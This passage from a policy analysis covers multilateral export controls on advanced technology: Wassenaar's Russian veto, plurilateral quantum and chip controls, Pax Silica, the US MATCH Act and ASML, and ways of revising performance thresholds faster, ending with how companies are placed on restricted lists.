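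Russia has not blocked every change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. In *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), the Italian chair reported that the December 2024 plenary adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and their components, and on technology for producing metal alloy powders for high-performance 3D printing. Members also clarified the entries on directed energy weapons, control systems for submersible vehicles and a type of coated wafer used in chipmaking.

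The following year's changes were more modest. Members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, which they judged to have no military significance. The Japanese chair's summary mentions no new controls. Both chairs gave examples, not complete lists, but neither mentioned quantum computers or AI chips, which would have been the most newsworthy additions.

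So the regime can still maintain its control lists. This has some value, because exporters benefit when governments delete obsolete entries or clarify vague ones, and countries outside the regime copy the revised lists. CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among those that have adopted similar controls.

The other members cannot expel Russia. Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need Russia's vote. Russia has reasons to stay, including international status and a veto over proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. CSIS also warns that trying to force Russia out could alienate other members and leave the regime "minus several".

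The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, under a South Korean chair, and was to mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. News reports up to 9 December give no outcome.

### Wassenaar minus one

Members that support a blocked proposal can still adopt its text separately, each under its own law. Officials and analysts call this "Wassenaar minus one". The result is a plurilateral control, meaning one that a small group of states adopts in parallel outside a wider regime. American and European officials discussed the idea at their joint Trade and Technology Council in January 2024, though some governments had already begun. Spain put quantum computers and other items on a national list in May 2023, and the Dutch government restricted some of ASML's older lithography machines that year, after American pressure. CSIS lists a wave of measures in 2024, including these:

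| Date in 2024 | Government | Technologies covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest type of transistor, 3D printing |
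| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |

The details show that these governments were working from a common draft. Britain, France, Spain and Canada all control quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, the machines' basic units, if the error rate is low enough. None has published a reason for that threshold, and the four are very unlikely to have chosen it independently.

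Their stated motives were also similar. CSIS quotes Britain as wanting to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system" and Japan as wanting to "supplement" Wassenaar. Norway, which followed in October, argued that a control works only if as many countries as possible adopt it, because buyers will otherwise get around it.

The American rule of 6 September 2024 gave other governments a reason to adopt the same controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export the newly controlled items worldwide, but created an exception for countries with equivalent controls. For example, an American company selling a cooling system for quantum computers to a laboratory in Paris must apply for a licence and wait for a decision unless France also controls that type of system.

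At the time of the CSIS analysis, eleven countries qualified for the exception: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. It covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for every one, because the Bureau compares the controls item by item. A government can thus join for quantum computers and stay out for chipmaking tools. This flexibility, which Wassenaar's single list does not allow, may explain why several governments joined so quickly. They also lost little by joining, since the exception spares their own buyers some paperwork and their exporters lose only a market that the governments were already inclined to restrict.

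Each EU member state can control unlisted items on grounds of public security, but goods move freely between member states. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a Commission vice-president, pointed out that a company could send a product from a member state that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. In May 2024 EU foreign ministers reviewed a Commission proposal to let the EU adopt controls discussed in Wassenaar even when Russia had vetoed them.

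The European Commission's 2024 update to its control list followed what the regimes had agreed, but its September 2025 update went further by adding quantum computers, chipmaking and testing equipment, and advanced computing chips. The changes took effect in November 2025.

The legal basis is Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets the Commission amend the list in line with the "obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. Usually, a commitment is a decision that the whole regime has taken. The Commission now reads the word to include a promise that EU states made within Wassenaar, even though the regime as a whole adopted nothing. The wording allows this, but a company that lost a sale could argue that a proposal creates no commitment if the regime did not adopt it. The list also binds exporters in Cyprus, which made no such promise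 because it is the only EU country outside Wassenaar.

In September 2026 the Commission used the same method. The Brussels Times reported that the update added equipment for developing and inspecting extreme ultraviolet lithography masks, machines for cleaning single wafers, and some advanced computing chips and assemblies. The Commission said the list included additional commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The chair's summary of the 2025 plenary mentions none of these items, so they probably came from those commitments rather than a consensus decision.

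### Faster, but less uniform

The main argument for this method is speed, since a single government can amend its list within weeks of having a text and doesn't need Russia's consent. In practice, the method has saved less time than that suggests. If the quantum and chip items were among the proposals that failed in December 2022, France took fourteen months to act on them and the EU as a whole took almost three years, which is about as long as a difficult proposal takes inside Wassenaar. The more important advantage is that governments can adopt controls that Russia could block indefinitely in Wassenaar.

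Businesses complain about differences between national controls. The Confederation of Finnish Industries told the EU that the trouble in Wassenaar had led to more "unilateral, non-harmonized decisions", and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules. But not all businesses wanted fewer controls. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar members to implement the proposals they had discussed, whether or not Russia vetoed them. A manufacturer that already needs a licence in Germany benefits if its competitor in another country needs one too.

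Wolf and Weinstein explain that most U.S. allies have little legal power to control exports beyond implementing the regimes' lists. Their laws generally do not let them control exports of an unlisted item to a particular country or buyer, except in cases such as those involving weapons of mass destruction or arms embargoes. Some have been widening those powers. Finland's new export control act took effect in September 2024, and Japan's economy ministry proposed stronger "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted goods when the buyer or use is suspicious.

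There is also a political difficulty. Under Wassenaar's founding document, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". A quantum computer entry that applies to all destinations is consistent with that promise, but the wording will do little to reassure Beijing if the same governments approve every sale to one another and refuse every sale to China.

The states in the smaller group adopt the same text separately and also have no shared forum. Wassenaar has its Experts Group, a working group for general policy and an annual meeting of licensing and enforcement officers, and its members exchange information on transfers. If British and Japanese officials disagree about what counts as a working qubit, no committee can settle it, and nobody is responsible for proposing a new threshold when 34 qubits becomes too low. So far the group has relied on drafts that members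 wrote for Wassenaar. If members stop submitting their best proposals there because Russia will block them, the group will run out of common text to adopt.

Wolf and Weinstein propose filling the gap with a fifth regime, run by a core group of allies alongside the existing four. They report that officials have mostly answered, politely, that this would be too difficult. Export control agencies lack the staff, no country has a clear idea of which technologies and members to include, and states that trade heavily with China fear retaliation. Wolf and Weinstein reply that governments can hire more experts, that the allies should write a common vision, and that a small group of allies and partners makes almost all the core technologies of concern.

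That last point is their strongest, because it means a new regime could work with few members. But it also means those few would bear the cost. CSIS adds that European governments worry China would see a new regime as a provocation. It also says many countries have built their law around the Wassenaar lists. Anyone who tried to replace the old regime would therefore have to maintain its lists.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

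In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a US-led grouping with easier terms that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It is easy to join because its founding declaration is non-binding, as Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, points out. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The European Commission joined on the EU's behalf on 25 June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

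A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when all seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten governments undertake to diversify their suppliers, reduce excessive dependence on any one source and work together to protect strategic technologies from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) gives the fullest account.

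They also plan five working groups, on incentives for innovation, AI adoption in strategic sectors, the security of production chains, secure hubs for investment and supply, and the resilience of technological infrastructure.

The declaration's shared definitions would not work in a control list. It defines sensitive technologies as software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. A customs officer could not use that definition to decide whether a shipment of processors is controlled. The declaration also does not create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Any control would need a later decision by each government, and none of the five working groups has a task like that of the Experts Group.

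Signing gave Singapore little protection from American export controls. On 19 November, four days after it signed, the new American licence requirement for chip sales to Singapore and four other countries took effect. The two measures are compatible, since a country can be an investment partner even if smugglers use its ports. But a signatory might reasonably have expected the United States to work with it on illicit transfers before requiring licences.

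The list of signatories matters more than the text. Four of the ten (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) are outside Wassenaar, so the declaration covers important trading and data-centre hubs that the regime does not. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the EU, Germany and the Netherlands among Pax Silica's members in June, but none of them signed in San Francisco. A group that hopes to coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment needs the Dutch government more than almost any other.

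*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, condemns the initiative as an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the AI supply chain. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports the complaint that it is too weak, because it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and lacks important countries such as Canada. Bean still thinks highly of its prospects as a small-group forum. It could give like-minded states the meeting place they lack if its working groups start to exchange draft control entries, though the published commitments do not require them to.

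### The MATCH Act

Both the licence exception and Pax Silica leave an ally free to decline. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would remove much of that freedom. Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026, and its Senate sponsors include Republicans Jim Risch and Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim.

The sponsors present the measure as a way to put American technology companies on equal terms with foreign competitors. The US government already restricts what American toolmakers may sell to Chinese chip factories and which machines there they may service. Where Dutch or Japanese rules are looser, the factory can buy from ASML or a Japanese supplier, so the American company loses the order and China gets a machine anyway. The sponsors want the same restrictions to apply to every supplier, and they doubt that ordinary diplomacy will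 achieve this soon.

The bill would therefore give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If an ally did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment made by that ally's companies. The Department can already do something similar under the foreign direct product rule, but it is not required to, and successive administrations have used that discretion as leverage in negotiations.

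If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026 and the deadline is counted from that date, it will fall at the end of May 2027. The EU takes about eleven months to incorporate a Wassenaar decision into its common list, more than twice as long as the bill allows. The Netherlands could meet the deadline only with a national measure, like the one it used in 2023.

The Dutch have the most to lose. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. Since 2023, the Dutch government has also restricted some of the older type, which use deep ultraviolet light. The bill would cover more of these older machines and affect the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts to keep printing accurately, so limiting servicing would gradually make those machines unusable.

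China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the company expects about 20 per cent this year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

The government objects on principle that each country sets its own export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the cabinet was working closely with Brussels, since the bill would affect the whole EU. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, has said that Europe must decide "our own economic future" (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act*).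 Yet the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, the same month Sjoerdsma first flew to Washington to lobby against the bill. The Dutch are willing to coordinate with the United States on supply chains, but they object to a deadline with a penalty attached.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill's limits on sales would only push Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster, and the company has told Dutch MPs that China could retaliate. ASML has an interest in making this argument, but a factory that cannot buy a Dutch machine does have a stronger reason to fund the development of a Chinese one. However, China has been trying to replace foreign tools for years, regardless of what ASML was allowed to sell, so the added effect of one more restriction is hard to estimate.

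The commercial argument has also weakened. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML reported record sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of €5 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, as demand for AI chips grew. At a 20 per cent share, China would account for about €2.3 billion of those sales. Losing that revenue would hurt, but ASML could absorb the loss more easily now than a few years ago.

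Support for the MATCH Act grew in Washington in the autumn, after news reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. On 8 December the House and Senate each released a draft of the annual defence bill, and both drafts include the Act in identical words. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), also authorises warships, aircraft and water projects, so legislators who oppose the export control provisions would have to vote against the whole bill to block them.

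Stan reports that the December text keeps the 150 days but softens other points. Companies would need a licence to service equipment at Chinese factories, whereas Quell had said the earlier version banned this servicing outright. Factories in China with non-Chinese owners would be exempt, which would help South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with plants there. The rules would expire after five years. Sjoerdsma flew to Washington again on 9 December for two days of talks. The bill had not yet become law, but a vote was possible that week.

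### Lost sales and American motives

The exemption for foreign-owned factories shows how hard it is to spread the cost of a control evenly. South Korea's chipmakers can keep their Chinese plants running, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers lose customers. Agreement on quantum computers was easier because few companies sell them and China was not yet a large customer, so several governments could adopt the same 34-qubit threshold within months. For lithography machines, one company in one country would bear most of the cost.

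A government in that position will want proof that the control serves security, and some Europeans doubt that American controls always do. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, writes in *Pax Silica* that the US National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. CSIS reports that one attraction of a wider group is that it could keep controls from disproportionately benefiting American companies. American policy has also given sceptics more reason for doubt. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, and within months members of Congress were asking the Dutch to give up more of ASML's sales there. SIPRI records that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because American policy changed. An ally that gives up a market at Washington's request has to consider whether Washington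 will still want the control in two years.

The suspicion that America restricts other countries' exports while protecting its own can be overstated. The restrictions in the MATCH Act already bind American toolmakers, which have lost sales in China. Another part of the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar the Commerce Department from approving sales of top-end AI chips to firms based in China. If Congress passes both, Nvidia will lose sales along with ASML, and the charge of protectionism will be harder to make.

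Distrust of this kind also affects how allies see the veto. Russia has used it to keep quantum computers and chipmaking tools off a common list, and most Western governments would gladly take it away. But in a group without vetoes, the Dutch government would be unable to stop a majority from adopting a definition that covered ASML's older machines and almost no other company's products.

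## Ways to change definitions faster, and why members resist them

A performance threshold begins to age as soon as governments agree on it, because chipmakers go on improving their products while officials turn the agreement into law. If performance doubles every d years and a revision takes L years, products outgrow the threshold by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If a revision takes 18 months and performance doubles every two years, performance grows by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, in that time. A threshold that matched the fastest machine on sale when members agreed on it would be about 60 per cent of the new maximum when it took effect.

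AI chips have improved faster than that. Based on Nvidia's data sheets, the TPP of its leading data-centre chip rose from 4,992 for the A100 of 2020 to about 36,000 for the B200, which reached customers around the end of 2024. TPP thus doubled about every 1.6 years, partly because the B200 puts two dies in one package. At this rate, it grows by a factor of 1.9 during an 18-month revision and by a factor of nearly six during one that takes four years, as a contested Wassenaar proposal can.

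Thresholds for training compute age faster still. At the six-month doubling time that Ansari reports, an 18-month delay means a gap of eight times.

As performance improves, a fixed threshold ends up restricting ordinary products. Governments can fix that by raising the threshold, but to close a loophole like the ones Nvidia used for the A800 and the H20, they have to rewrite the definition.

### Thirty years of computer thresholds

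The best evidence on how governments cope with outdated definitions comes from export controls on computers. From the early 1990s, the United States measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a study for Congress, traces the threshold above which exporters needed a licence.

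| US decision | Threshold, MTOPS | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in "tier 3" countries, such as China, Russia and India |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
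| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The number rose seven times in ten years, doubling about once a year on average. The rise reflected softer policy after the Cold War as well as faster machines.

The later increases followed the market closely. In August 2000 officials relied on industry forecasts for the next six months. Manufacturers expected computers with eight processors and a performance of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the threshold at 28,000. The government based the 2002 increase mainly on forthcoming machines with 32 Intel processors.

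Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that the system was ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how users could link uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. An Indian computing centre on the US Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. The president's reports justifying that year's two increases did not mention that clusters had overtaken the thresholds. The August report also covered only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on computers below the new limit.

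In February 2000 GAO objected that officials justified increases by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that no law or regulation defined. In 2002 it found that the rise to 190,000 was "not adequately justified" and relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations, as IT World Canada reported. GAO had also asked for a panel of experts to study alternatives. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying the question, but neither supplied documentation when GAO asked for it.

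### The new formula of 2006

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance, or APP:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate at which each processor adds and multiplies 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), vector machines mattered more for national security, and the old measure had failed to distinguish them from clusters of cheap processors. Under the first threshold of 0.75 WT, a buyer could have an ordinary cluster of up to 2.5 teraflops without a licence, but a vector machine of only up to 0.83 teraflops.

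The members have since raised the threshold at least seven times.

| Threshold, WT | Members agreed | US change took effect | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | December 2005 | April 2006 | 4 |
| 1.5 | December 2009 | June 2011 | 18 |
| 3.0 | December 2011 | July 2012 | 7 |
| 8.0 | December 2013 | August 2014 | 8 |
| 12.5 | December 2015 | September 2016 | 9 |
| 16 | December 2016 | September 2017 | 9 |
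| 70 | December 2021 | March 2023 | 15 |

(An increase to 29 came between the last two rows.)

Commercial products again prompted the changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) traces the rise to 3.0 WT to the spring of 2010, when two leading manufacturers announced eight-core processors. The limit later rose from 29 to 70 after large servers of the kind that banks and hospitals use had approached it. Members chose 70 to leave room for "a few years' growth", according to the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). They were making up for a slow procedure by decontrolling machines that had not yet been built. If performance doubles every two years, the new limit allows for about two and a half years of growth.

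Much of the delay arose in Washington. Under a 1998 law, the president must justify each increase to Congress and then wait 60 days (originally six months). The Commerce Secretary sent the justification for the rise to 70 WT in January 2023, thirteen months after the members had agreed to it, and a quicker vote in Vienna would not have shortened that gap.

The 2006 formula also shows how hard it is to predict which property will matter. Its designers left out calculations on short numbers because these overstated a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. AI models run mostly on short numbers, which is why TPP counts them. The Bureau had also considered suggestions to measure memory and interconnect bandwidth, but found that these raised problems of definition or required too much confidential data from manufacturers. The AI chip controls later used both properties.

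### Thresholds that follow the market

Since officials kept raising the threshold to match what was on sale, they could write that practice into the definition. The threshold would be a multiple of the performance of, say, the fastest mass-market processor or the best chip made outside the group, and officials would recalculate it each year without negotiating.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control of this kind, which would have loosened by itself as downloadable models improved. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a guide by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the rule exempted an unpublished model if it was less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download, even if its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. But a Chinese developer could also have loosened the control by publishing a stronger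 model.

For chips, the natural index is the best Chinese product. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the processing power of Nvidia's H200 about 32 per cent above that of Huawei's 910C. That implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the Huawei chip, two and a half times the American threshold of 4,800. But an index based on one chip's speed does not account for how many China can make. If Huawei can make only a limited number of 910Cs, unlimited imports of equally fast chips would still add a great deal to China's computing power.

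An index also needs a definition of availability, which GAO found missing, and the companies that hold the sales data profit from a broad one. The index would track the market but not what a buyer could do with the product, which is the reason for controlling it.

### Expiry dates and provisional listings

Another approach is to let every entry lapse on a fixed date unless members renew it. Old entries do linger. Until the December 2021 plenary, Wassenaar members controlled technical data on four manufacturing processes under wording unchanged since 1996, although makers of golf clubs and cars had long used those processes. Certain magnetic tape recorders stayed on the list until 2013.

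If renewal needed consensus, though, an expiry date would let any member delete an entry by withholding its consent. Russia can already block new entries, and within a few years it might also remove every existing one it disliked. An expiry date is therefore safe only if a majority can renew the entry, or if the entry is part of one country's own law.

The United States has set an expiry date for some controls in its own law. In December 2012 the Wassenaar members dropped controls on some software and technology for aircraft control systems, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security kept them as national controls. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) extended the controls on "fly-by-wire" software and technology, which carry a pilot's commands electronically, until 20 June 2015 while the Bureau continued negotiating for a multilateral control.

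That was also a provisional listing, a control that applies while members are still arguing about it. A regime could make this collective by having every member apply a proposed entry for, say, a year. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs has such a power under the UN's 1961 drug convention, which lets it ask countries to control a substance provisionally while the World Health Organization (WHO) is still assessing it.

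Exporters have the strongest objection. If members reject the entry after a year, the customer may already have bought elsewhere, and nobody will compensate the company that obeyed. A government could also propose an entry mainly to freeze a rival's sales. A short time limit with no automatic renewal would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### Letting specialists, a majority or silence decide

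Governments can also write the purpose of a control into an agreement and let a technical body set the numbers. The EU's AI Act does something similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a model because the European Commission can update the Act's compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

One objection is that setting a threshold is also a commercial decision, and much of the expertise is in the companies it affects. The Commerce Department's advisory committees on export controls include representatives of the firms that make the controlled goods. GAO's complaint about the 2002 increase illustrates the risk of officials depending on such advice.

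Three families of treaties go further and let members change technical lists without everyone's active consent.

When a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention proposes a change to the lists of chemicals, the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change, silence from all members for another 90 days counts as approval. The change normally takes effect 180 days later, so the whole procedure takes about a year. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

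Members first changed the lists after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries in October 2018, and the Council backed them in January 2019. After an objection, the entries went to the conference, which adopted them by consensus that November together with a Russian proposal. They took effect in June 2020, twenty months after they were proposed, even though no government had a commercial reason to protect Novichoks.

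Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, members can "adjust" the timetable for phasing out a chemical that the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt the change with two-thirds of the votes cast, as long as these include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The result binds every member, including those that voted against it. In November 1992 the members moved the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996, and the adjustment took effect ten months later. Adding a new chemical is much harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

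The drug conventions are the fastest. The WHO's experts recommend a change, and the 53 member states of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on it. A simple majority is enough under the 1961 convention, while the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances requires two-thirds. The WHO's experts recommended controls on carfentanil, an opioid far stronger than fentanyl, in November 2017, and the Commission adopted them in March 2018. Decisions under the 1961 convention bind each country once it receives the notice. In 2020 the Commission removed cannabis from that convention's strictest schedule by only 27 votes to 25.

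These precedents show that states will accept majority decisions on technical lists, but the circumstances were favourable. Carfentanil has only a tiny lawful market. CFCs had a large one, but their makers were already developing substitutes. A new threshold for AI chips could cost one company billions of dollars and leave it with no substitute to sell. The Montreal rule might still suit an export control regime, because its double majority protects both groups of countries. A regime could require a majority of the states that make the item as well as a majority of all members. But if only two or three states make the item, this comes close to giving each of them a veto again.

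### Thresholds in proposed AI agreements

Recent proposals for international agreements on AI must solve the same problem with higher stakes. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Further training of existing models could use no more than 10²³ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

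These limits are very low. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, while the American remote-access rule begins at 12 million. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's V3 used three times as much training compute as their ban would allow. They set the limit below the current frontier because they expect better algorithms to achieve more with each operation. Their thresholds would therefore tend to fall over time, whereas governments kept raising the old computer thresholds.

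The revision procedure combines several of the designs above. The head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either government could make the change lapse by refusing to approve it.

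Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training above a set limit. They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible trigger for scrutinising a cluster. These figures are poorly matched, because a cluster at the scrutiny threshold, equal to about 100,000 H100s, could reach the training ceiling in 28 hours at full speed.

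Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the thresholds regularly, using tests of what models can do. If a new model matched an older one's scores with less computing power, the panel could adjust the threshold. This would index the threshold to training efficiency instead of sales. The idea is sensible, but they admit that such tests are still imprecise and recommend a large safety margin.

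### Controlling too late, or controlling what everyone sells

The choice between these designs depends partly on which mistake a government fears more. If it controls an item too late, it cannot get back what companies have already shipped. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* counted more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, awaiting export to Chinese companies. A rule adopted after delivery could have stopped further shipments, but the chips already delivered would have stayed in Chinese data centres for years.

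Controlling widely available goods does less visible damage. Exporters lose orders to foreign competitors, and officials spend their time on harmless applications. After the United States raised its computer thresholds in 1996, the number of computer licences it issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's earlier 1998 report, *Export Controls*. If most of the 353 fewer licences were for routine cases, the old threshold had wasted a great deal of effort. But GAO also found that exporters, now responsible for screening their own customers, were sending the government incomplete information, so it lost track of some buyers.

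If a control threshold is set too low, officials can raise it, although exporters may not regain the customers they lost. This is a reason to make short-term controls easy to add but hard to keep without evidence. The reason is weaker when the item is sold elsewhere, because delaying a sale then costs the exporter money without keeping the item from the buyer.

### Why governments keep the veto

Governments guard control lists as closely as treaties, though they often describe them as technical annexes, partly because money is at stake. Even the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, could not agree on a threshold for controlling them. When the United States unilaterally raised the threshold in their bilateral agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500.

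National legislatures also resist giving up the power to change definitions. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard remained, but the 1998 law obliged him to keep them. Two years later the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's requirements. Since Congress would not let the president change a control threshold freely, it is unlikely to let a majority of foreign governments do so.

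Majority voting also carries a risk for states that hold the majority now, because they could lose it. Western states would probably win most votes in Wassenaar today. But if the regime admitted every country, as China's supporters at the UN would like, importing countries would far outnumber the suppliers and could vote to loosen the lists.

Deciding definitions by vote can also strain alliances. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom in the Texas National Security Review, describes mistrust and violations among its members even though conditions for cooperation were highly favourable. The United States responded to weak enforcement by applying its own controls in its allies' territory, which caused political crises. A state that loses a vote on a threshold still has to enforce the result against its own companies. If it does so half-heartedly, the other members get a stricter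 list but weaker controls. A veto at least exposes the disagreement before the rule takes effect.

Even Scher and colleagues, who believe a mistake could lead to human extinction, give both great powers a veto. They evidently doubt either would join without one.

### Would faster rules have caught the redesigned chips?

No foreign government could veto the American rules on AI chips, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security took a year, from October 2022 to October 2023, to close the gap that let Nvidia sell two redesigned chips, the A800 and H800. It took another 18 months to restrict a third, the H20. Officials spent that time noticing the problem, deciding whether it mattered and drafting a rule. These delays are therefore a poor argument for abolishing the veto in multilateral regimes.

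Most of the designs in this section would not have shortened it. A threshold tied to the market would have risen, which would have helped Nvidia. An expiry date would have made officials review the definition, but probably not within the first year. Even the drug conventions' four months would have been too slow for the A800, which Nvidia had ready within weeks.

An emergency power like Scher and colleagues' 30-day rule might have let an official stop A800 sales in November 2022 and then ask for a permanent change. But the official would first have had to decide that the interconnect test was a mistake, and the Bureau had deliberately included that test only a month earlier. The H20 letter of 2025 shows that the United States can already act quickly against one company once it decides to.

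Changing definitions faster also has limited value if buyers can get round the control in other ways. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and points to better algorithms and a growing grey market in chips. A faster procedure would not address either problem.

Allies' votes matter more for chipmaking machines, many of which are Dutch or Japanese. New generations of lithography machines also arrive years apart, so a year-long procedure would do far less harm there than it does with chips. The obstacle is the Dutch government's unwillingness to give up ASML's sales. A majority vote would override the Dutch objection but would not make the Dutch any more willing to enforce the result.

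## How a company is listed, and how it can contest this in national law

Once a government puts a company on a restricted list, exporters may need a licence to sell it even ordinary goods that they could sell without one to an unlisted company in the same country.

The multilateral regimes keep no common list of companies, so a company on the American, British and Japanese lists must contest each listing separately under that country's law. The UN and the EU have bodies that review their own sanctions listings, but these bodies cannot remove a company from a national export control list.

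Designation differs from the other measures a company might face in what it does and in how much the government has to prove. In the United States the differences are roughly these:

| Measure | What it does | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Item control | Requires a licence for a product | That the product matches the entry's wording and numbers |
| Entity List designation | Restricts exports to a named party | Reasonable cause to believe that the party's activities harm, or may come to harm, US security or foreign policy |
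| Financial sanction | Freezes a party's assets and bars Americans from dealing with it | If the party sues, enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion |
| Criminal conviction | Punishes the party | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

Officials can list a company for what they think it may do next, so a listing is not a finding that the company broke the law.

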